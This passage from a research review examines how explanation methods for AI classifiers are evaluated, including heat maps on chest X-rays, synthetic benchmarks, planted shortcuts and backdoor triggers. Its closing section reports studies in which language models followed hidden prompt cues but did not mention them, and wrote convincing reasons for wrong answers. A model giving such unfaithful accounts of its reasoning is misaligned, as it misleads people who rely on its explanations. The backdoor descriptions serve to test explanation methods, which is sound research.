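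Annotators don't know how the model f reached its decision, so more annotators or stricter instructions can only make H(x) a better description of why the label is right, not a description of f.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth: the features responsible for the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction, even if they are spurious. Human annotators try to record the first kind in their rationales, but a test of faithfulness needs the second. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that nothing guarantees that a model has learned the reasons contained in its dataset.

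Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging faithfulness by how much an explanation helps people. They imagine a method that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations and reject the others, so they would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Similarly, a method that highlights sensible words without regard to the model could get a high agreement score.

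Ju and colleagues give the best reply to Jacovi and Goldberg, although they too oppose using human rationales as ground truth. Many attribution methods use no human annotations, so if one picks out the same words as people do, the similarity probably comes from the model. By this argument, a high score is some evidence that the model used the marked words, while a low score remains ambiguous. Brinner and Zarrieß rely on similar reasoning when they call strong overlap a good indicator that a method has selected sensible rationales.

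A high score is weaker evidence that a model used the words people highlighted if the explanation method could have selected those words for another reason. Brinner and Zarrieß's method favours connected stretches of text, as people do, and this preference could raise its agreement with human highlights for any model. A researcher could estimate such effects by applying the method to an untrained model, which has not learned to use the highlighted words. If the untrained model's explanations score nearly as high, the trained model's high score is weak evidence that it uses those words.

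Some recent work avoids the problem by measuring plausibility and faithfulness separately. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, uses overlap with human highlights only to measure plausibility, and tests faithfulness by removing words.

### One explanation method, three scores

An agreement score depends on the model being explained as well as on the quality of the explanation method. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) showed that the score can change a great deal when researchers apply the same method to another, equally accurate model.

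They started with a neural network trained to recognise 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the activity and gradients in a late layer of the network. They then made two altered versions of the network by training it further on X-rays that radiologists had annotated with outlines of the disease. The training minimised

classification loss + α × ‖E − M‖²

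where E is the explanation, M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, and α sets how much the explanation counts. This pushed the heat maps into the outlines. For the other version, they replaced M with 1 − M, which pushed the heat maps out.

The table shows results on separate X-rays for atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) and for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (widening of the central part of the chest). AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. The hit rate is the result of the pointing game.

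| Model | Atelectasis: AUC | Atelectasis: hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Heat maps pushed in | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Heat maps pushed out | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM and the outlines were the same in every row, so the hit rates must have changed because the networks changed. Someone who tested Grad-CAM on only one network could have concluded that it was excellent at finding an enlarged cardiomediastinum or that it never succeeded, depending on which network they chose.

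Baniecki and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly evaluate the model rather than the explanation method. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that the score depends on both. The extra training may have taught the networks to use different parts of the X-ray, and Grad-CAM may have shown that change correctly. Or the training may have changed the networks' internal calculations so that Grad-CAM produced a different picture even though the networks still used the same evidence. In that case, Grad-CAM's picture must have been wrong before the training, after it, or both times.

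Two models can reach the same answer from different evidence, as one using "film" and another using "marvellous" would. Grad-CAM may therefore be faithful even though it gave different explanations for models that behaved alike. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many existing tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Grad-CAM would be unfaithful under that assumption, but similar AUCs don't mean that the networks agreed on every X-ray. Hiding parts of the X-rays would better show what each network used.

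The effect was usually smaller in Baniecki and colleagues' broader experiment, which combined three types of network with four other explanation methods. They measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that were inside the outline, and compared networks trained to align with the outlines to networks trained to do the opposite. Most differences were below 0.1. The largest was 0.243, for a vision transformer explained by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. Its two versions had almost identical AUCs, 0.724 and 0.723. Some other combinations lost accuracy, and the training worked poorly for layer-wise relevance propagation. Each network was trained with a single random seed, so the exact differences are uncertain.

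### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

The outlines came from *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), which compared seven heat map methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. The methods located disease poorly, and the researchers concluded that doctors couldn't rely on them to interpret models. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the result as a failing of the heat maps.

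The conclusion is reasonable if doctors want to use heat maps to find disease. A heat map that points to the wrong part of the chest is no use for that, whatever caused the error. But the scores don't establish that the heat maps misreport what the models used, because there are at least three possible causes:

- The methods may be inaccurate. Grad-CAM calculates its map on a coarse grid and then enlarges it, so it will match a small or irregular outline poorly even if it is centred in the right place.
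- The models may have used something other than the disease, such as the laterality markers that DeGrave and colleagues found.
- The models may have used valid evidence outside the outline. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so a model that did the same would also need the edges of the chest.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. According to Baniecki and colleagues, Watson and colleagues (2022) blamed inconsistent explanations of medical images on the models rather than on the explanation methods.

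Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *Mask of truth* that the model can be the cause. They trained networks to recognise five conditions in X-rays from PadChest, another public collection. After filtering, they had 93,203 images with masks that trace the lungs, so they could hide either the lungs or everything else.

For all five conditions, networks trained on complete X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. On the lung-only images, they performed near or below chance for some conditions. The researchers also trained networks on X-rays with a large rectangle removed around the lungs. These reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the X-ray's direction and the patient's birth year and sex. Faithful heat maps for networks like these would often highlight areas outside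 the lungs.

Some of what the networks used may have been valid evidence. The heart is outside the lung masks, and fluid around the lungs can be visible there too. Cutting out the lungs exactly also leaves their shape visible. When Sourget and colleagues showed the networks a rectangle around the lungs instead of the lungs alone, performance improved considerably, so some of the evidence was right next to the lungs. But they also found signs that the networks used the borders of the images, which are unlikely to contain valid evidence of disease.

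The same approach gave a different result for photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone reached an AUC of 0.78. With a rectangle around the disc removed, the AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The disc would therefore be a reasonable reference for explanations of those networks, while the lungs would be a poor one for the X-ray networks, a difference that an agreement score would not have revealed.

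### How to separate the causes

The most direct way to find out whether a model used the marked evidence is to hide that evidence. For the 452 X-rays with marked regions, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region and counted how many correct answers changed. Any black rectangle might disturb a model, so they also tried one of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The table shows the results for the four systems that used the X-rays:

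| System | Correct answers that changed with the marked region hidden | With an equal region hidden elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% |

The marked region mattered more than the other region for every system, so the radiologists' marks coincided with some of what the systems used. But every system kept at least 66% of its correct answers when the marked region was hidden. Some of these answers probably depended on redundant evidence, because in 176 cases radiologists had marked more than one region for the same finding, and the researchers hid only one at a time.

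In another test, the researchers replaced the whole X-ray with one from a different patient. When the new X-ray had the opposite label, the four systems still kept between 40% and 52% of the answers that had been correct for the original. Redundant evidence within the original X-ray can't explain this. The systems changed fewer answers when the new X-ray had the same label, so they were responding partly to the disease. Still, a benchmark based on the assumption that every correct answer comes from the marked region would be wrong about many of these answers.

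These interventions use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can show what a model depends on before anyone runs an explanation method. If hiding the marked region changes the answer and the heat map doesn't include that region, the method has missed something the model depends on. If hiding the region makes no difference but changing something outside it does, the model's reliance on that outside feature accounts for at least some of the low agreement. Researchers can then use X-rays from other hospitals to test whether the feature is valid.

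Comparing two methods on one model is less informative. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, makes such a comparison on a breast lesion detector. It uses 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them containing a lesion at a known position. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the model and records the effect, overlapped with the lesions much better than Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the model's internal activity.

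The detector and the images were the same, so the methods must have caused the difference. But we know only where the lesion is, not which pixels the detector used to find it. Eigen CAM could have been less accurate, or it could have included surroundings that influenced the detector. Lago and colleagues treat the overlap as a measure of plausibility and assess fidelity separately.

Researchers can test the third unknown, the annotation, by changing it while keeping the model and the method fixed. *Position* (2026) recommends creating several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results on each. Chiang and Lee did this on a small scale when they varied the annotators' instructions, and the scores for integrated gradients changed. A large change shows that the score depends on how people marked the evidence. A stable score is less conclusive, because all the annotators may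 have missed the same evidence.

Tests that remove or change words have limits too. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on short film reviews. Leave-one-out scores a word by deleting it, Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE scores phrases while padding out the other words. The tests measured how well each method's scores predicted the effect of changing the text, and higher is better:

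| Method | Test that deletes words | Test that replaces words | Test that pads out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each attribution method ranked first on the test most similar to its own procedure. The tests are a kind of attribution method too, so a high score may show only that the method and the test work in similar ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also finds that published measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

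This is a more serious problem for ranking explanation methods than for checking a particular reason. If a hospital wants to know whether a model's diagnosis depends on the shadow that a radiologist marked, it can often get useful evidence by comparing the effect of hiding the shadow with the effect of hiding an equal area elsewhere, even if researchers can't agree on the best general measure of faithfulness.

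## Can explanations be tested against a known answer instead?

Researchers who plant the ground truth in the data don't need annotators. The reference is complete, and nobody can disagree about it. But it describes the data rather than what the model uses, and a model may rely on only part of the planted feature or on other features as well.

### Shapes on a noisy background

For their benchmark, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated grey images of 64 × 64 pixels containing tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. In the simplest task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right. The other three tasks are harder:

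- The shape multiplies the background's brightness instead of adding to it.
- The shape moves and rotates from image to image.
- Both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on whether they are equally light or dark, or one of each.

Each task came with three backgrounds: random noise, the same noise smoothed into cloudy patches, and photographs from ImageNet. That made 12 datasets of 40,000 images. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on each, plus a linear model for the simplest task, and made the shapes strong enough for the models to average at least 80% accuracy. They then ran 16 explanation methods on images that all the suitable models had classified correctly.

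One of their scores is the share of all importance that falls on the shapes:

importance inside the shapes / importance in the whole image

If a method assigns 40 points of importance across the pixels and 30 of them fall on the T, it scores 0.75. The score does not penalise a method for leaving out part of the shape, because a model might need only one corner of the T to recognise it. In the two tasks with a single shape in a fixed place, the reference includes both possible places, since the absence of an L is as informative as the presence of a T. Another score measures how far the importance would have to move across the image to match the shapes.

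For comparison, Clark and colleagues scored four maps made without a model: random numbers, the image itself, and the output of two edge detectors. The explanation methods often did not score significantly better than these maps. On the smoothed backgrounds, one edge detector beat nearly all the explanation methods when the shape moved and when both shapes were present. No explanation method was best throughout, and networks with similar accuracy could produce very different explanations.

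The edge detector could find the shapes easily because their edges were by far the sharpest in the image. The filter that smoothed the background was more than six times as wide as the one that softened the shapes. Clark and colleagues warn that the moving shapes stand out more than most objects in real pictures do. The detector's success, like that of the fixed list of opinion words in the signed reviews, shows that a method can score high without any information about the model. It does not explain why the explanation methods scored low, since the networks may really have used the background.

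### A feature that helps without predicting the label

Suppose a blood test for a disease has these typical readings:

| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 13 |
| Men | 14 | 17 |

No single cut-off works, because an ill woman has a lower reading than a healthy man. But a model that subtracts 4 from every man's reading gets 10 for healthy people and 13 for ill people, so it classifies every patient correctly. If the disease is equally common in women and men, a patient's sex alone does not help to predict it. Statisticians call a feature like sex here a suppressor variable. It is not associated with the label, but it lets the model remove unwanted variation from a feature that is.

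The medical example is based on one in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021). They worry that a doctor who sees "sex" highlighted will conclude that sex is a risk factor for the disease. They therefore propose a minimum requirement that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label.

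To test methods against this requirement, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class affected pixels in the top left and bottom left. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the top left and top right. A linear model can use the top right to estimate the distractor's strength and subtract it from the top left, so the top-right pixels are suppressors.

The AUC measured how well each method ranked the pixels affected by the class above the others. Even when the models classified almost perfectly, LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values scored only about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Four methods came close to a perfect score, including Pattern, which measures how each feature varies with the model's output.

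The blood test shows why Pattern succeeds. The model's output is

reading − 4 × sex

with sex equal to 1 for men and 0 for women. The gradient for sex is −4, so a gradient method highlights it. But across patients the output depends only on whether they are ill, and illness is unrelated to sex, so the covariance between sex and the output is 0. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works through a similar two-feature problem mathematically. Several methods always give the suppressor some importance when the features are correlated, while Pattern and three others give it exactly none.

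However, the model does use the patient's sex. Changing that entry from female to male, with the reading unchanged, lowers the output by 4. An explanation that leaves out sex therefore describes the disease better than it describes the model. Wilming and colleagues recognise this difference and deliberately choose association with the label as their criterion, because they think people take highlighted features to be related to what the model predicts. That criterion is reasonable for a scientist looking for causes of a disease, but for someone checking what a model depends on, the benchmark would count a faithful explanation as an error.

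The same problem affects XAI-TRIS. Smoothing the background makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use the pixels around a shape to estimate and subtract the background behind it. In most cases, scores were lower on these backgrounds than on plain noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. They count any importance outside the shapes as a false positive, but some of it may correctly show which pixels the network uses. PatternNet, a version of Pattern for neural networks, did well on the simplest task but not on most of the others, and did especially badly when the shape moved.

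A recent benchmark makes a similar assumption. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Since the scenes don't predict the shape, it treats any importance assigned to the background as "definitely an error". But such importance isn't necessarily an error if a network can use the background to correct for something, such as the general lighting of a photograph. Clark and colleagues give lighting as an example of a suppressor.

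### Questions that define their own evidence

Results are better on *CLEVR-XAI* by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), which uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A network answers questions about a scene, such as what colour the small sphere is, and the objects that matter for the question serve as the reference. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which was only moderately good with suppressors, did well here. This may be partly because the plain backgrounds contain little that a network would need to correct for. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that the objects cast shadows, so the evidence isn't strictly confined to the objects and some of it still falls outside the reference.

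*QUACKIE* by Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) applies the idea to ordinary text. It turns question-answering data into a classification task, where the model must predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The sentence with the answer is the correct explanation by definition, so nobody has to judge which words are important. Although that sentence makes the label right, the model may not have used it. The model could predict that a question is answerable because the question shares many words with the rest of the passage, much as the sentence-pair models relied on word overlap.

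### Taking the answer from the model

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* avoids this gap by measuring the reference on the model itself. It extends FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of cartoon birds by Hesse and colleagues. Each bird has six parts (beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body), and a particular combination of parts determines its class. The importance of a part S is

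f(x) − f(x without S)

where f is the network's output for the class. If the output falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the beak disappears, the beak's importance is 0.6. A network that had learned to ignore beaks would produce a different reference.

Removing part of an ordinary photograph leaves a hole unlike anything in the training data. Here the program draws the background where the beak was, and the network has already been trained on images of birds with missing parts.

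The 2026 study compared nine methods on three kinds of data: silhouettes of the birds, their outlines converted into sequences of numbers, and tables with three features. It measured the overlap between each method's importance scores and the reference, where 1 is a perfect match. On the silhouettes, no method scored above 0.38. On the sequences, RISE, which hides random parts of the input, scored highest at 0.52, while KernelSHAP scored only 0.007. On the tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and the next best method scored 0.78.

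The gradient's result is less impressive than it looks. For the tables, the researchers divided the range of each feature into 100 steps and defined its importance as the change in output when the feature drops by one step:

f(x) − f(x with feature j lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × the gradient for feature j

The reference is therefore almost the same as the gradient. As in the comparison by Ju and colleagues, a method did best on the test most like itself. A reference measured on the model also depends on how the researchers change the input, and removing one part at a time can miss redundant evidence.

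### Planting a shortcut in ordinary data

A less artificial option is to keep real data and add one misleading feature. A researcher could insert an invented word such as "florp" into some of the film reviews used for training and label all of those reviews positive. If adding "florp" to a negative review then makes the model answer "positive", the model has learned the shortcut, and a faithful explanation of that answer should give the word a high score. Researchers do something similar with language models by planting hints in the prompts.

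In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) planted several kinds of shortcut in text data, some consisting of a single word and others depending on a combination of words. They then checked how highly different attribution methods ranked the planted words in BERT and in an older type of recurrent network. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts. Scoring each word by the overall size of its gradient worked remarkably well for BERT. Small choices in how researchers turn gradients into word scores made a large difference, so a single verdict on all gradient methods would have hidden this result.

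In these tests, the researcher knows which word to look for, but someone checking a real model usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to depend on planted signals and tested attribution methods along with two other kinds of explanation. The explanations could reveal a visible signal to a user who already knew what to look for, but were ineffective when the signal was unknown, especially if it was something like a blurred background. A heat map can highlight a tag in the corner of an image, but blur has no single location, just as LIME couldn't express the sepia tone of a "retro" photograph.

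Adebayo and colleagues also found the opposite error, where attribution methods sometimes suggested that a model depended on the planted signal when it did not. A test that includes only models with the shortcut can't detect this error, because a method that always highlights the tag would get a perfect score.

### Backdoor triggers

Security researchers study a similar planted shortcut called a backdoor. An attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to one target class. The trained network behaves normally on images without the trigger, but when the trigger is present it predicts the target class, whatever else the image shows.

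*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) was the first paper to use triggers to evaluate explanations. It put backdoors into 36 ImageNet classifiers, varying the trigger's size, position, colour, shape and texture. In one example, a yellow square in the corner makes a network label any picture "tench", a kind of fish. When the square was added to a photograph of a harvester, the heat map highlighted the hay instead of the square.

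Lin and colleagues' main score was the IoU between the trigger and a box drawn around the highlighted area. They also replaced the pixels inside that box with the originals and counted how often this restored the network's right answer. The two scores could differ sharply. For a small corner trigger in one network, Grad-CAM had an IoU of only 0.16, but replacing the pixels in its box restored the right answer every time. A box that contained the trigger but was about six times as large would produce both results. They concluded that only one of the seven methods they tested could uncover the whole trigger.

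Four years later, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, found problems with this procedure. It used a fixed threshold to decide which pixels counted as highlighted, drew a box around them even if they were scattered, and treated negative scores differently for different methods. Ya and colleagues took the absolute value of all scores, kept exactly as many top-scoring pixels as the trigger contained, and dropped the box. With the same networks and triggers, LIME moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top on two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB.

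They then checked the reference itself by using an optimisation program to search each backdoored network for other patterns that produced the target label. Many of the patterns it found were far from the planted trigger and worked better than it did, so the network responds to more than the planted square. The network may also have learned only part of the square, in which case a faithful explanation will cover only that part and get a low IoU.

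Their illustration compares three methods on a picture with the planted trigger and on the same picture with a different pattern that also activates the backdoor:

| Method | IoU with the planted trigger | IoU with the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.00 (first) | 0.13 (third) |
| Backpropagation (plain gradient) | 0.47 (second) | 0.28 (second) |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 (third) | 0.50 (first) |

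The complete reversal is more dramatic than the average results. The next table shows the average ranks of four of the seven methods, with the CIFAR-10 result before the GTSRB result (1 is best):

| Method | Procedure of Lin and colleagues | Corrected procedure | Corrected, with other patterns | Corrected, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.25 / 6.50 | 1.00 / 1.25 | 2.00 / 3.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
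| Occlusion | 1.50 / 2.50 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 1.67 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 / 2.25 | 3.00 / 2.75 | 2.00 / 1.33 | 3.00 / 3.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 / 6.50 | 7.00 / 7.00 | 6.00 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 6.00 |

With the other patterns, LIME lost its lead but stayed in the top three, and Grad-CAM was still last or nearly last. LIME may have dropped partly because it uses image patches, which suit a plain white square better than a less regular pattern. Some of these ranks mean little, since no method had an IoU above 0.07 with one of the three other patterns on CIFAR-10.

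Ya and colleagues propose to repair the benchmark by changing how the network learns the backdoor. In each round of training, a program looks for the most effective trigger that overlaps little with the planted one. The network then learns not to give the target label in response to that trigger, while still responding to the planted one and classifying clean images. Among the effective triggers that one search method found on CIFAR-10, the share close to the planted trigger rose from 42% before the repair to 100% after it.

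"Close" is a loose standard here. On CIFAR-10 it means an IoU above 0.3 with the planted trigger, a square of nine pixels, so a nine-pixel pattern that shares only five of them passes with an IoU of 5/13, or 0.38. The repair therefore makes the network rely on pixels in or near the square, but not necessarily on the whole square. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.7% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.6% to 93.9% on GTSRB. Ya and colleagues consider this acceptable because these networks will be used only for testing. But the less they resemble ordinary networks, the less a test on them can show about explanations of ordinary networks.

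LIME, occlusion and feature ablation ranked in the same order on the repaired networks as they had under the corrected procedure before the repair. Correcting how researchers turned heat maps into scores affected the ranking of these methods much more than retraining the networks did.

### What should a benchmark guarantee?

Yang and colleagues set out four conditions for a benchmark of attribution methods. It should leave the model unchanged during the test, use inputs like those in the training data, provide a verifiable correct answer, and have a score that responds to small differences between explanations. They rate other types of benchmark between 2 and 3 out of 4, and their own, BackX, at 3.5.

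BackX also uses backdoors, but its main test is whether an explanation can be used to undo the trigger's effect. The researchers replace the highest-scoring pixels with those from the clean original, then measure how far the target class's output falls and how far the true class's output recovers. The second measurement guards against rewarding a method for finding pixels whose alteration merely confuses the network. All nine methods in the study were better at suppressing the target class than at restoring the true one.

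The results depended on settings that many comparisons don't mention. Gradient methods did better when Yang and colleagues ignored the sign of the scores. Methods that average gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients, did better on the network's raw outputs than on its probabilities, while methods like Grad-CAM did better on probabilities. With the best settings for each group, the gradient and path methods generally beat methods like Grad-CAM, which agrees with Grad-CAM's poor results in the study by Ya and colleagues. But BackX leaves out LIME, occlusion and other methods that alter the input, on the grounds that they are unreliable and slow. Ya and colleagues ranked those methods highest, so the two benchmarks can't confirm each other's results on which method is best.

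The four conditions are sensible, but the ratings come from the designers of one of the competitors and give every condition equal weight. They also leave out the important question of whether a method that does well on the benchmark will do well on features that nobody planted.

### Removing the highlighted features

Tests such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency work on natural features and need no reference answer. Their main weakness, apart from redundant evidence, is that the altered inputs are unlike the training data. Without "are marvellous together", the invented film review reads "A slow start, but the two leads and the film never drags." If the model becomes less confident, the cause may be the missing evidence or the ungrammatical sentence. Chess positions and the cartoon birds are exceptions, because removing a piece or a beak leaves an input the model can handle normally.

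One remedy is to remove the highlighted features from the training data as well and retrain the model. The altered inputs then resemble the training data, but the test no longer evaluates the original model, and Yang and colleagues object to it for this reason. They also note that the removed area can itself carry information about the class. If a method highlights a dog precisely, deleting those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. A better explanation leaves a clearer hole, so the test may give a good method a bad score.

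Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) developed a version for graph neural networks in *GInX-Eval*. They removed the links that an explanation method considered most important, continued training the network on the reduced graphs, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Many popular methods, including gradient-based ones, did no better on this test than choosing links at random.

The same procedure can check a benchmark's reference answer. If researchers remove the links that are supposed to determine the label and the retrained network is as accurate as before, the network can predict the label from something else. Researchers could also delete the annotated words from all the film reviews and train a new model. If the new model did almost as well, the annotators must have left out a lot of useful evidence, whether valid or spurious. If it did much worse, the annotated words carried information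 that it couldn't get from the rest of the text. That would make them a more credible reference, but it wouldn't prove that the original model used them.

### Do the results apply to natural features?

Planted features differ from most natural evidence. A trigger is usually small, has a definite position and determines the answer by itself, whereas a film review's verdict may depend on several phrases that each contribute a little. A method could therefore be good at finding planted squares but poor at dividing credit among phrases. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* acknowledges this limit and recommends synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation on real applications.

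The benchmarks don't even agree with each other. LIME's results range from the best to the worst:

| Test | LIME's result |
|---|---|
| Planted triggers, with the corrected procedure | First of seven methods |
| Bird outlines as sequences | Second of five for overlap |
| Bird silhouettes | Last of six for overlap |
| Tables with three features | Last of six for overlap |
| Images with suppressors | About 0.6, where guessing gets 0.5 |

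These tests use different networks, settings and definitions of the right answer, so the results don't contradict each other. On the silhouettes, LIME was the best method at separating the bird from the background but the worst by overlap, because it assigned importance to the wrong parts of the bird. But if a ranking changes this much from one planted feature to another, we have little reason to expect any of these rankings to hold for natural features.

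A planted feature that is easy for people to see is not necessarily easy for an attribution method to find, so a method that misses a bright square may still detect subtler evidence. In BackX, Yang and colleagues found that making the trigger more visible did not make attribution methods better at locating it. They suggest that a network can learn an obvious trigger without adjusting its internal numbers very finely.

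Results from tests with planted features are most likely to apply to natural features that resemble them. The source tag on the horse photographs was accidental, but it was as small and distinct as a planted trigger, and heat maps revealed it. A hospital that suspects its X-ray model relies on laterality markers could train a second model of the same type on images with an artificial marker and check which explanation methods reveal it. It should also test the methods on a model that doesn't depend on the marker, to catch false alarms. Success would make those methods more credible for detecting markers, but not for detecting differences in sharpness or contrast.

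## What changes when a language model explains itself?

Attribution methods need either access to a model's internal numbers or many altered copies of the input. A large language model writes text in response to instructions, so anyone can use the easier method of asking it why it gave an answer. Researchers call the reply a self-explanation.

Some self-explanations are extractive, meaning that the model copies out the input words it gives as its reasons. For the invented film review, it might list "marvellous" and "never drags". Such a list has the same format as a human rationale, so the same agreement scores apply. In other self-explanations, the model writes its reasons in sentences, either before or after its answer. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and developers train some systems, known as reasoning models, to write a great deal of it. Because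 a language model generates each word from all the text before it, chain of thought can influence the answer, but reasons written after the answer can't.

A language model can give reasons that people accept even if it didn't use them to reach its answer. It learns by predicting the next word in human writing, much of which consists of people justifying their opinions. If someone asks why the film review is positive, "the leads are marvellous together" is a likely continuation however the model arrived at "positive". The model could write an equally good reason for someone else's answer. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its replies, which may favour reasons that sound human. Brandl and Eberle (2024) raise this possibility in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, but say outsiders have too little access to the models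 and training data to check it.

### Words that the model highlights

Brandl and Eberle compared three sets of words from the same texts: the words people marked, the words the model gave as its reasons, and the words that scored highest under layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They used four open models, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral.

One task was to classify short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. For 263 English extracts, Brandl and Eberle reused rationales that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues had collected. For another 250, native speakers had marked rationales in the English originals and in Danish and Italian translations. The other task was to decide whether each of 989 English news articles contained evidence of a particular sign of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. Brandl and Eberle asked the model for reasons only when it had answered correctly.

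At first, the models listed about 80% of the words in the film extracts, whereas people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore told the models not to list more words than people had marked. This limit helps a self-explanation match the human rationale, but LRP had the same advantage because they kept only as many of its top-scoring words as people had marked.

The table shows the range of Cohen's kappa across the four models for the English texts:

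| Task | People and self-explanations | People and LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Film extracts | 0.32 to 0.60 | Slight at best |
| Abuse of vulnerable workers | 0.06 to 0.16 | About 0 |
| Abusive working and living conditions | 0.15 to 0.27 | About 0 |
| Excessive overtime | 0.15 to 0.37 | About 0 |
| Physical and sexual violence | 0.24 to 0.44 | About 0 |

On the English film extracts, only Mixtral scored below 0.53. Agreement was mostly lower in Danish and Italian, although Llama 3.1 reached 0.54 to 0.59.

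For three of the four models, self-explanations of the English extracts even matched the human rationales better than Thorn Jakobsen's groups of annotators had matched each other. But the comparison favors the models, because Brandl and Eberle combined about eight annotations per extract and kept the words that at least half of the annotators had marked. A majority choice leaves out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's marks. The models may also have seen the film reviews during training, and Brandl and Eberle can't rule out that the models had seen human rationales too.

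To test faithfulness, the researchers masked each set of words, as in the comprehensiveness test. Self-explanations and LRP did about equally well overall. Since self-explanations were also more plausible than LRP, Brandl and Eberle conclude that they are good explanations for text classification.

But the human rationales did about as well on this test as the other two. The annotators knew nothing about the models, so asking a model for its reasons revealed no more about which words mattered than asking a person did. The models probably did use many of the words that people marked, because otherwise masking those words would have had less effect than masking the words LRP chose. The test doesn't show that self-explanations contain any other information about the model.

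LRP often gave its highest scores to the instructions in the prompt instead of the text to be classified. If those scores were accurate, words selected from a review could not fully explain the model's answer, and people annotating the review could not have marked the words that mattered most.

A model's self-explanation can become more like a human's without becoming more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change. An edit is faithful if the decision does change when the model is given the new text. Larger models made more faithful edits, and these also targeted the words in human rationales more often. But when the prompt guided the models to work from rationales, their edits matched human rationales better, which would improve an agreement score, and changed their decisions less reliably.

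### A hint in the prompt

Written reasons are harder to compare with highlighted words, but researchers can test them by planting a shortcut. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the cue, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this test to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was a pattern in the order of the answer options. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this cue but never mentioned it in their explanations. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

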